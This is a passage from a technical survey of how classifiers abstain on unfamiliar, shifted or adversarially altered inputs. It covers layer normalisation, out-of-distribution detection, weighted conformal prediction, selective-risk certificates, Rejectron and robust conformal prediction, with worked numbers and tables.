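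Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit away from the data. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network puts a finite limit on the expected output at every input, whatever the training set. In experiments with finite networks, the outputs of those without layer normalisation continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the training data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off.

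The proof applies to networks that predict a number under squared error. It averages over random starting weights and relies on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues showed that no such limit holds across all networks with layer normalisation that fit the training data equally well.

Even where the logits have a limit, it may be too high to keep confidence low. Suppose a vision transformer normalises 768 activations just before its last layer, producing a vector of length √768, or about 27.7. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can reach 27.7. With 1,000 classes, a lead of 14 over every other class already gives 99.9% confidence. Layer normalisation stops confidence from approaching 100% along a ray, but it does not ensure low confidence on a particular unfamiliar image.

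### Familiar features in unfamiliar images

Confidence often does fall on realistic unfamiliar images. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested convolutional image networks and a text transformer on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to drift towards a constant. For an ordinary classifier, this constant is close to the class frequencies in the training set, so ten equally common classes would each get about 10%. They argue that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker activations in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms determine the output.

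This is compatible with the ReLU theorem. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis considers only inputs of length at most 1, whereas Hein and colleagues' theorem requires inputs that grow without limit. Unfamiliar content can shrink the gaps between logits even though scaling up the same input would eventually widen them. However, the drift is only a tendency, with adversarial inputs as an exception, and Kang and colleagues could not yet say when or how far one can rely on the drift.

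They also used the drift to make a network abstain. The network predicted the reward for each action instead of class probabilities, with +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns −3.5 on average, so a network whose predictions drift towards the average rewards will abstain. The network abstained more often as the shift increased, and earned more reward than an ordinary classifier. But that classifier couldn't abstain, so the experiment doesn't show that predicting rewards is better than abstaining when softmax confidence falls below a threshold.

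Softmax confidence is therefore still useful for detecting unfamiliar images. Pearce and colleagues report that a random familiar image receives higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one between 75% and 99% of the time, depending on the dataset and network, where guessing would give 50%. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically add only one to five percentage points. Pearce and colleagues found that the failures were due less to extrapolation than to overlap, meaning that familiar and unfamiliar images produced similar features in the final layer.

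*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that logit-based scores mainly detect the absence of familiar features, which would explain both the successes and the failures of these scores. In one of the paper's experiments, a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes had an average of about ten strongly active features for images of those classes and about six for images of the other four. An unfamiliar object usually lacks some of the features that raise a known class's logit, so its highest logit tends to be lower.

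To test this, they trained a network on eight kinds of object and used blurring to identify which features responded to the object rather than the background. They then examined images of seven other kinds. For the image that the network scored as most novel, the logit dropped by about 7.5, of which 6.2 came from missing object features that normally raise it. Some of the unfamiliar images scored as least novel activated these features more strongly than an average image of the predicted class, so a threshold on the logit would accept them.

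The hypothesis also predicts errors that a higher threshold would not remove. If a photograph contains a car and an unknown vehicle, the car alone can produce a high logit for "car", and the network fails to flag the unknown vehicle. A partly hidden familiar object may show too few familiar features, so the network abstains unnecessarily. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects, the chance that the network ranked one above an unblurred unfamiliar object fell from 67% to 54%.

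New categories are especially hard to detect when they closely resemble a known class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a similar known one. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A score based on distance from the training features separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance, at 54%, because classifying the training images had never required features that distinguish dogs from cats.

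Li and colleagues found similar overlap in larger networks, including two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each network, they trained a linear detector on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real system could do. Even this detector could not clearly separate the harder sets of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. They treat its errors as unavoidable for any method that uses those features, but that claim is too strong because a nonlinear detector might do better. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) found that small weights in the last layer suppress some features that help distinguish known from unknown classes, so ordinary scores miss this information. Detection improved when they compared the features before and after this suppression.

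Training on more classes can also help. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same ten plus 80 more, keeping a further ten classes for testing. The extra classes raised the chance of ranking a familiar image above an unfamiliar one from 76% to 89%. This method requires labelled images of many other classes, which a laboratory may not have.

### Training for low confidence on noise

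Hein and colleagues proposed adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident predictions on them. They made half the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half by drawing random values, then blurred both and restored the contrast. Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and noise images.

A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), first alters each noise image to make the network as confident as possible. It may change each pixel value by up to 0.3, and it searches for the worst change in 40 steps. The network then learns to give low confidence to the altered image. The search makes training about as expensive as standard adversarial training. The table gives the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10:

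| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise images added | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

ACET did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it worked on altered noise, where the simpler method failed. But it made no difference on CIFAR-100 or classroom photographs, which are much more like the images a deployed system might receive than noise is. For a network trained on house numbers, however, ACET cut the average confidence on classroom photographs from 72% to 15%, so the benefit also depended on the training data.

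The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET. ACET raised the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. The low confidence on altered noise is only an experimental result, since a search can miss an alteration that produces higher confidence. Other methods can certify low confidence throughout a small neighbourhood of an unfamiliar image.

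More recent work replaces noise with images closer to the training data. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes a method that generates plausible but unfamiliar images and trains the network to have low confidence on them. Networks with standard training produced a long tail of overconfident predictions even on clearly unfamiliar images. The method reduced this tail, including for networks trained on ImageNet.

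### An extra class for unfamiliar images

Another remedy is to add a "none of the above" class and train it on outlier images. If this class has an ordinary logit, the theorem still applies, and a known class may have the largest logit far from the data along any given ray. Rashid and colleagues therefore made the extra class's logit a weighted sum of the squares of the final-layer features, with positive weights, so that it grows faster than the other logits, which use the features themselves.

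In the earlier example, this could mean adding x² as a third logit alongside 2x and −x. At x = 1, the first class has a probability of 71% and the extra class 26%. At x = 3, the first class falls to 5% and the extra class rises to 95%. Rashid and colleagues proved that with such a logit, no known class can reach a probability of 1 in the limit. For ReLU networks, they proved that the extra class ends up with the highest probability along almost every ray.

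They compared the method with several alternatives, including outlier exposure, which trains the network to give equal probabilities to all known classes on outlier images. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted. The far-away inputs were random noise multiplied by 10,000. The other columns are averages over six sets of unfamiliar images within the normal pixel range:

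| Method | Far-away noise (CIFAR-10) | Six test sets (CIFAR-10) | Six test sets (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51% | 77% |
| Density model fitted to the features | 0% | 38% | 66% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 12% | 60% |
| Extra class, ordinary logit | 20% | 6% | 28% |
| Extra class, squared features | 0% | 6% | 26% |

The 20% is an average over five training runs, and its reported error is what we would see if one run failed completely and the other four succeeded completely. Squaring the features removes this unreliability but makes almost no difference on the six test sets, where the two extra-class methods are within each other's margin of error. Both methods' advantage on these sets comes from having a class trained on outliers.

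That training used 300,000 outlier images, and its success depends on how well they represent the unfamiliar images the network later receives. Li and colleagues argue that neither outlier exposure nor an extra class solves the underlying problem, because the network still isn't trained to decide whether an image comes from the training distribution. On CIFAR-100, the squared-feature method still accepted about a quarter of the unfamiliar images, even though two of the six test sets consisted of noise.

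## What can still be guaranteed when deployment data shift

The guarantees from calibration assume that calibration and deployment images come from the same distribution. To get a guarantee without that assumption, an engineer must know or assume how the mix of images has changed, obtain a stream of new labels, or assume a limit on how complicated the rule linking images to labels can be.

### Weighting the calibration images

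If the only change is a covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore set coverage. Each calibration image x gets a weight equal to the density ratio

w(x) = (how common images like x are in deployment) / (how common they are in calibration)

Split conformal prediction then only needs to change how it picks the cutoff q. The engineer adds up the weights of all the calibration images and the new image. The cutoff q is the smallest calibration score such that the calibration images scoring q or less account for at least 1 − α of this total. If no calibration score meets this condition, the method returns every label.

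In the earlier example, 90% of the calibration slides were easy and 10% were hard, and a new specialist clinic made the deployment mix half and half. An easy slide now has weight 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a hard one has weight 0.5/0.1, or 5. For 1,000 calibration slides, the last two columns give the weight of the slides whose prediction sets contain the right diagnosis:

| | Slides | Total weight | Covered with the old q | Covered with the new q |
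|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 500 | 475 (95%) | 495 (99%) |
| Hard | 100 | 500 | 225 (45%) | 405 (81%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 900 (90%) |

The weighted count shows that the old q covers only 70% of the new mix. Raising q brings average coverage back to 90%, apart from a small correction for the new slide's own weight. Coverage on hard slides is still below 90%. Raising q also makes the sets larger, so a system that answers only when a set has one label will abstain more often.

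Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative, because 100 hard slides now account for half the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a standard measure of this loss, and it falls from 1,000 to 360.

The method fails where deployment images have no calibration counterpart. The formal condition, given in *KMM-CP* (2026), is that anything that can occur in deployment must also be able to occur in calibration. Otherwise the density ratio divides by zero. If 10% of deployment slides carry a stain that no calibration slide has, no weighting of the calibration slides can represent them. Even if the weights are correct for the other slides, overall set coverage can fall to 81%, as in the earlier example with unfamiliar images.

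Being able to return every label offers some protection in principle. With α = 0.1 and a total calibration weight of 1,000, any new slide with a weight above 111 gets a set containing every label, which amounts to an abstention. But engineers usually have to estimate the weights from samples, and the estimates are least reliable for the kinds of images missing from the calibration set.

A similar method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues credit to Podkopaev and Ramdas, handles label shift with weights that depend on the class instead of the image. It requires the class frequencies in deployment, which a laboratory may not know until it has labelled some of the new slides.

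### Weighted bounds on wrong answers

Weighting can also limit the errors of an abstaining system directly. Bai and Jin (2026) use e-values for this in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*. E-values are non-negative numbers whose averages have a known upper limit. Let L be 1 if the classifier's label for a new image is wrong and 0 if it is right. From the calibration data, their method computes a number E for the new image such that the average of L × E is at most 1. The system answers only when E ≥ 1/α. When it answers, αE is at least 1, so L is at most αLE. The average of L over all images, counting abstentions as zero, is therefore at most α.

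This limits the share of all images that receive a wrong answer. Bai and Jin limit the share of answers that are wrong by applying a multiple-testing procedure to the e-values for a whole batch of images. Both limits apply to averages over repeated calibration sets and batches, and neither has the separate failure probability δ in Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee.

Under covariate shift, the density ratios enter the formula for E. If the engineer knows them exactly, the limits hold for any sample size. With estimated ratios, Bai and Jin prove only that the limits hold as the samples grow and the estimates converge to the truth. Their one test under shift used drug molecules, whose chance of entering the test set depended on molecular weight. The method kept the errors under control with estimated ratios, but the shift was mild because no molecule's sampling weight was as much as twice another's.

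### When nobody knows the weights

A system can satisfy a limit on selective risk by answering almost nothing. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a minimum acceptance rate. The operator requires the system to answer at least a fraction β of deployment inputs, with at most a fraction α of those answers wrong. The procedure takes n labelled calibration examples and m unlabelled deployment inputs. It either returns a threshold with a certificate that both limits hold, or refuses to certify. The probability of a false certificate must be at most δ.

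They assume covariate shift with a density ratio no larger than some constant B, so every kind of deployment input also occurs in calibration. If the procedure knows the weights exactly, the difficulty depends on the slack s, which is the highest acceptance rate compatible with the error limit minus the required rate β. Certification becomes possible once s exceeds roughly

(1/κ) · √(β/n) + √(β/m)

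up to constants and logarithms. Here κ is how far the error rate on the last inputs accepted before that highest rate exceeds α. The labelled examples establish the error rate and the unlabelled ones establish the acceptance rate. Halving the slack requires about four times as much of both.

If the procedure knows only the limit B, no amount of data is enough in general. Liu and colleagues proved this for α = β = 1/2 and B of at least 2. Their construction divides part of the input space into many small pairs of cells. In one version, the classifier is wrong 75% of the time in one cell of each pair and 25% of the time in the other. One cell is 1.5 times as common in deployment as in calibration, and the other is half as common. There are two cases:

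- If the error-prone cell is always the more common one, the error rate across the pairs in deployment is 62.5%, and no threshold meets both limits.
- If the safer cell is always the more common one, it is 37.5%, and the system could answer up to 75% of inputs within the error limit.

Labelled calibration examples show which cells are error-prone, and unlabelled deployment inputs show which cells have become more common. To tell the two cases apart, a procedure needs both kinds of data from the same pair. For any n and m, there is a construction with so many pairs that the procedure almost never gets both kinds from any one pair, so the two cases produce nearly identical data. A procedure that issues false certificates at most one time in eight must therefore issue no certificate at least half the time in some situation where a good threshold exists.

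This is a worst case, and a real change of scanner is unlikely to alternate in this way. A laboratory would also set an error limit far below 50%. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every bounded shift, but not one that relies on known structure in the shift.

The workable version in *Certify or Refuse* assumes that the weight is constant within each of K cells, into which the engineer divides the inputs before seeing the data. The procedure estimates each cell's weight from its share of deployment inputs and its share of calibration inputs, and adds a margin for estimation error. If the weight varies within a cell and is correlated with the errors there, the certificate can be false, and the problem cannot be detected from unlabelled data.

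Liu and colleagues audited this procedure and several alternatives in 1,024 synthetic settings, with at least 1,000 simulated runs in each. The last column counts the settings where false certificates were significantly more frequent than the permitted 5%:

| Method | Settings where it issued certificates | Settings with too many false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 583 | 0 |
| Weights estimated by cell | 8 | 0 |
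| No guarantee on the acceptance rate | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates used without a margin | 1,024 | 662 |

The failures of weighted conformal prediction do not contradict its theorem, which concerns set coverage, not selective risk or acceptance rate.

Estimating the weights was safe but required a very large number of examples. In one setting, the procedure with exact weights needed 16,384 examples to certify every time, and the one with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. Part of this gap comes from other differences between the two procedures. With about a million examples, using finer cells lowered the certification rate from 100% with four cells to 72% with eight and zero with 16. For comparison, Ianni and colleagues developed their skin-slide system on 5,070 slides.

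The paper's only test on real data had two language models answer questions, with calibration on one collection (SQuAD) and deployment on questions about news articles (NewsQA). The operator required answers to at least 60% of questions with at most 10% wrong. The procedure refused to issue a certificate in all 2,000 trials, 1,000 with each model. The deployment labels later showed that, within the error limit, one model could answer only about 5% of the questions and the other about 21%. Refusal was therefore right, but it is weak evidence for the procedure, which also refused in most of the synthetic settings where exact weights allowed a certificate. For the weaker model, using the estimates without a margin produced a certificate in 99.9% of trials. Every one of these certificates was false, and about 28% of the answers were wrong.

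### Old thresholds, new weights and new labels

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured how controlled changes in the data affect a certified threshold. Their data included short text requests that a classifier sorts by intent, some of them "out-of-scope", meaning that they match no known intent. They ran five trained classifiers 30 times each, with a 10% limit on selective risk.

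For label shift, they raised the share of out-of-scope requests. In the original pool it was about 6%. At 30%, the old threshold gave a selective risk of 24.7%, roughly two and a half times the limit. They then compared two ways of reweighting the calibration data:

- Weights based on the true class shares brought the risk down to 6.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests.
- Estimated weights allowed it to answer 68.7%, but the risk was 13.3%, which is above the limit.

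The test of conditional shift kept the same requests but turned some confident, correct answers into errors. Because the mix of inputs was unchanged, every density ratio was 1 and reweighting had no effect. Recalibrating on new labels did help when the shift affected 5% of the confident, correct answers, bringing selective risk to 8.7% at an acceptance rate of 51.7%. When it affected 10%, recalibration never produced a certificate, which is unsurprising because the added errors alone use up about the whole 10% error allowance.

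The number of labels needed also rises steeply as the true error rate nears the limit. Priye and colleagues calculated this for a 10% limit, a total failure probability of 5% and an 80% chance of obtaining each certificate. If the true error rate is 5%, a single certificate requires 179 accepted calibration examples, while separate certificates for 50 groups, such as 50 diagnoses, require 450 per group. If the true error rate is 9%, the 50 certificates require 13,407 examples per group. A moderate shift can therefore make a certificate unobtainable in practice even when the system still meets its limit.

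In one test, a monitor obtained true labels for 5% of requests and checked two warning signals at 40 points in time. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% conditional shift only 11.3% of the time. By the time such a monitor raises an alarm, the system may have given many wrong answers.

Neither study tested a shift on images. Priye and colleagues included photographs of skin lesions, but took the calibration and deployment images from the same source. Even then, lowering the error limit from 20% to 10% reduced the certified acceptance rate from 100% to 52%.

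### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

If true labels keep arriving, a system can maintain average set coverage without any assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple update. Let αₜ be the miss rate that the method uses to compute the cutoff for image t, and let errₜ be 1 if the resulting prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. Then

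αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target miss rate and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged. A hit raises αₜ by 0.001. The two movements balance when one set in ten misses.

The proof uses only this arithmetic. If αₜ falls below 0, the method returns every label, so it cannot miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the method returns an empty set, so it must miss and αₜ falls. As a result, αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T images gives

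average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (γT), with the last term taken at t = T

The numerator is bounded, so the largest possible difference shrinks in proportion to 1/T. With α₁ = 0.1 and the same settings, the difference is at most 91/T, or about 9 percentage points after 1,000 images and 0.9 after 10,000. Over the first 90 images, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and is uninformative. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the cutoff fluctuate more.

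A guarantee of long-run average coverage is weak. A method that returns every label nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time achieves exactly 90% coverage but is useless. A laboratory could also have frequent misses for a month after changing its scanner, then months of oversized sets that bring the average back to target.

In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) proved bounds for shorter periods. Their 2021 bound of this kind required knowing the size of the shift, and it assumed a particular statistical model of the data and a predictor that never changes. The 2022 method needs none of these. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the prediction sets are built so that they adapt to shifts sooner, but the long-run guarantee is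 the same.

The need for labels is a serious obstacle for an abstaining classifier. The pathologist labels the slides the system refers, but normally nobody checks the slides it answers. Updating the cutoff on referred slides alone would fit it to the wrong population. A laboratory would have to send every slide to a pathologist, which defeats the purpose of the system, or use a version of the method that works with labels from a random sample. Even then, the guarantee applies to set coverage, not to the error rate among the answers.

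### Guarantees for arbitrary test data

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) places no restriction on which inputs appear in deployment. In one example, a system trained before 2019 to classify lung scans later receives scans showing COVID-19. The method uses a batch of unlabelled test inputs instead of new labels, and it relies on a strong assumption about the labelling rule.

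The guarantee assumes that some function in a known class gives the correct yes-or-no label for every input, in both training and deployment. The class must have a limited VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, where points inside the interval are labelled "yes", the VC dimension is 2. Intervals can produce all four labellings of two points, but no interval can include the outer two of three points and exclude the middle one.

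The unlabelled inputs are essential because an adversary can exploit a single mistake. If the system accepts an image that the classifier gets wrong, the adversary can fill the whole test set with copies of it. A rule fixed in advance would accept every copy unless it already rejected that image, but a rule chosen after seeing the batch can detect the suspicious cluster.

For example, suppose the correct answer is "yes" inside an unknown interval and "no" outside it. If the training data contain "yes" points with "no" points on either side, only the interval's endpoints are uncertain, so abstaining on test points in the two gaps between the outermost "yes" points and the nearest "no" points guarantees zero errors. If every training point is "no", the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training points. Abstaining in each gap that contains more than k test points, and answering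 "no" elsewhere, then guarantees at most k errors.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of limited VC dimension:

1. Choose a classifier h from the class that fits all the training labels.
2. Look for another function g in the class that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which g and h disagree, and repeat step 2. If not, stop.

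When the algorithm stops, the inputs that h answers incorrectly make up at most a fraction ε of the batch. If there were more, the true labelling function would qualify as g, and the search would continue. The algorithm never rejects a training input, because g and h agree on all of them. It also rejects few new inputs from the training distribution, because they resemble the training inputs and the class has limited complexity.

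Let v be the VC dimension, and suppose there are n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled test inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, wrong answers make up at most 2ε of future deployment inputs, and the system rejects at most ε of inputs from the training distribution, where

ε = √(8v · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

The error rate is a share of all deployment inputs, so the selective risk can be higher if the system rejects many of them. The rejection rate in deployment has no fixed limit, since a system that receives only unfamiliar inputs may have to reject them all, but it can exceed ε by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions.

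The bound requires a lot of data even for simple classes. With v = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 10%, so the guarantee permits wrong answers on 20% of deployment inputs. Ten million examples reduce ε to 1.2%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no algorithm can shrink the sum of errors and rejections faster than √(v/n). Without a shift, the error falls roughly as v/n.

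### A fixed price for abstaining

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, obtained the faster rate by measuring success differently. As in Chow's rule, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs a smaller amount c. Their algorithm considers every function in the class that fits the training labels, works out which would make the classifier's total cost on the test batch highest, and chooses abstentions to make that worst case as low as possible. The expected cost per input is at most

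c · (total variation distance) + 2v · log₂(3n) / n

With v = 10 and n = 100,000, the last term is about 0.4%. If 10% of deployment inputs are unfamiliar and an abstention counts a tenth as much as an error, the total is at most 1.4%. Kalai and Kanade point out that this nearly matches what an engineer could achieve by knowing in advance which inputs are unfamiliar and abstaining on exactly those.

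Total variation distance can overstate the problem. If a laboratory stops receiving half of its usual mix of slides, the other half becomes twice as common and the distance is 0.5, but no slide is unfamiliar and the classifier's error rate can at most double. A refined version of the bound accounts for this, and with the same v and n it gives a penalty of about 0.7%.

In *Certify or Refuse*, by contrast, bounded density ratios were not enough, because Liu and colleagues allow errors to vary across inputs in any way. Kalai and Kanade assume noise-free labels from a function of limited complexity, so the classifier's error rate on familiar data is close to zero and doubling it does little harm.

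### Why these results do not carry over to deep networks

The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, which is often in the millions. If v and n are both one million, the formula for ε gives about 11, which is uninformative as a bound on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1.

Rejectron would run into the same difficulty. A large network can often fit all its training labels and also give the opposite of h's answer on almost every test image. In step 2, the algorithm would find such a network and reject nearly the whole batch, including familiar images.

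Both algorithms also need a subroutine that finds the function in the class with the fewest errors on any given dataset. Kalai and Kanade note that this is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for many simple classes. Ordinary neural network training can replace the subroutine, but then the theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

Real labels are also noisy. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the best function in the class has an error rate of η, no method can guarantee errors and rejections below a multiple of √η. Reducing η a hundredfold therefore lowers this bound only tenfold. Both papers assume that the labelling rule stays the same, so neither covers conditional shift.

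Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a simpler method might be adequate for some applications. It trains a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, then rejects any input that is clearly from the test set. The method has no comparable guarantee, because a dense cluster of misclassified test inputs can lie so close to the training data that a simple classifier cannot separate the two.

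## What can be proved about abstention under small adversarial changes

The guarantees for arbitrary test data do not carry over to deep networks, but much more can be proved if the attacker starts from an ordinary image and can change it only slightly. An engineer chooses a measure of distance between images and a radius ε, then looks for guarantees that hold for every change within that radius.

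### Detecting altered images and classifying them

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that letting a classifier abstain at most doubles the radius of adversarial change it can withstand, if we ignore computing time. This is a smaller advantage than one might expect, since it seems easier to notice that someone has tampered with an image than to work out what it originally showed.

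The theorem compares two kinds of robustness:

- An ordinary classifier is robust on an image if it gives the right label to every version within the radius, including the original.
- An abstaining classifier, which Tramèr calls a detector, is robust on an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within the radius, either gives the right label or abstains.

Robust accuracy is the share of images on which a system is robust. Given any detector with a certain robust accuracy at radius ε, Tramèr constructs an ordinary classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at radius ε/2:

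1. Run the detector on the received image. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it abstains, search the images within ε/2 of the received one for any that the detector accepts, and return the detector's label for that image.
3. If there are none, guess.

Suppose that the detector is robust on a benign slide x, and an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the detector answers on x̂, the answer is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it abstains, the search in step 2 always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ instead. By the triangle inequality,

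distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the detector's label for x′ is also right. The new classifier therefore returns "benign" whatever the attacker does within ε/2.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other, but it can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. Tramèr's classifier likewise searches for an acceptable image near the one it received.

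The theorem also has a converse, in which a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector answers only if the classifier gives the same label to every image within ε/2 of the one received, and otherwise abstains. If an attacker changes an image x into x̂, at a distance of up to ε, some image halfway between is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly, so the detector either returns the correct label for x̂ or abstains. Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof needs a midpoint, which exists for the usual distances between pixel values but not for every metric. The detector also abstains on any unaltered image where the classifier's label changes nearby, so its accuracy on unaltered images may be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy.

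### What published detectors implied

The search in step 2 is impractical for a deep network, so nobody would deploy the constructed classifier. The theorem is still useful for judging claims about detectors, because the construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered by an attack, reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. Nobody knows whether unlimited computation at prediction time could close that gap.

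Tramèr therefore converted the published results of 14 detectors into claims about classifiers. A detector fails on an image if it mislabels the original, abstains on the original or misses the attack, so its robust accuracy is at least 100% minus the sum of those three rates. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the rates were 5%, 20% and 19%, so its robust accuracy was at least 56% at a distance of 4. The theorem then implies that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2 exists, and that the detector's makers could write it down. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy.

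Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best at the time. The margin was two percentage points for one and more than 40 for several. One detector of altered handwritten digits had a claimed accuracy of at least 74% against changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8. Most of the 14 evaluations used fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector, and later attacks broke many of the detectors.

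Results for certified systems, whose robust accuracy is proved, fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 39% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. A separately developed certified detector reached 37% with changes of up to 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr considers this weaker evidence than it looks, since unlimited computation clearly helps with certification.

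The theorem does not rule out useful detectors, such as a fast detector that matches a classifier at twice the radius. The proof also doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the triangle inequality.

The theorem's definition of robustness matters more for abstaining classifiers. It counts abstaining on an unaltered image as a failure, so the theorem implies little about a system that refers many ordinary images. Ianni and colleagues' skin-slide system, at its middle threshold, answered 46% of specimens and got 94% of those right, so its robust accuracy could not exceed about 43%. For a detector with that robust accuracy, the theorem would guarantee only a mediocre classifier. The definition also always counts abstaining on an altered image as a success, so a detector can satisfy it even when an attacker forces the detector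 to refer every slide.

### Moving the threshold to allow for an attack

Ordinary conformal prediction can fail badly under attack. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, calibrated prediction sets on CIFAR-10 to contain the true label 90% of the time. On adversarially altered images, the sets contained it about 30% of the time.

They restored it by limiting how far an attack can move the score. The base score S(x, y) is an ordinary conformal score that lies between 0 and 1. The method then has four steps:

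1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Average the base score over the noisy copies.
3. Apply Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, to the average. This gives the smoothed score S̃(x, y).
4. Calibrate on smoothed scores to get the usual cutoff q, then return every label whose smoothed score is at most q + ε/σ.

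Averaging helps because the noisy copies of an image and of its altered version largely overlap when ε is small compared with σ. No base score can then have very different averages over the two. The exact statement is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a function can change:

|S̃(x̂, y) − S̃(x, y)| ≤ (distance between x̂ and x) / σ

The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. On an unaltered image, the true label's smoothed score is at most q with probability at least 90%. The attack can raise this score by at most ε/σ, so with at least the same probability, the score stays within the new cutoff and the set still contains the true label.

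If ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.5, the cutoff moves by 0.25. Suppose calibration accepts labels with an average base score of up to 0.80. Since Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84, the new cutoff is 1.09, which corresponds to an average score of 0.86. If the base score is one minus the softmax probability, the set now includes every label with an average probability of at least 14%, instead of at least 20%.

This radius is very small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and a Euclidean distance of 0.125 allows an attacker to change each by about 0.002, roughly half a step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The noise is heavy by comparison. A larger σ reduces the shift in the cutoff but makes the noisy copies harder to recognise. Gendler and colleagues found that networks unable to cope with the noise often produced large, uninformative sets.

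### The gap in the first guarantee

The Lipschitz bound applies to the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a deep network. In practice, the software averages over a few hundred noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues left the resulting error to future work. Yan, Romano and Weng pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) that the guarantee is invalid without a bound on that error.

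Bounding the error separately for each calibration image does not work well, because the cutoff depends on all of them. If each of 10,000 calibration averages has an independent 99.9% chance of being within its bound, the chance that they all are is 0.999^10000, or about 1 in 22,000.

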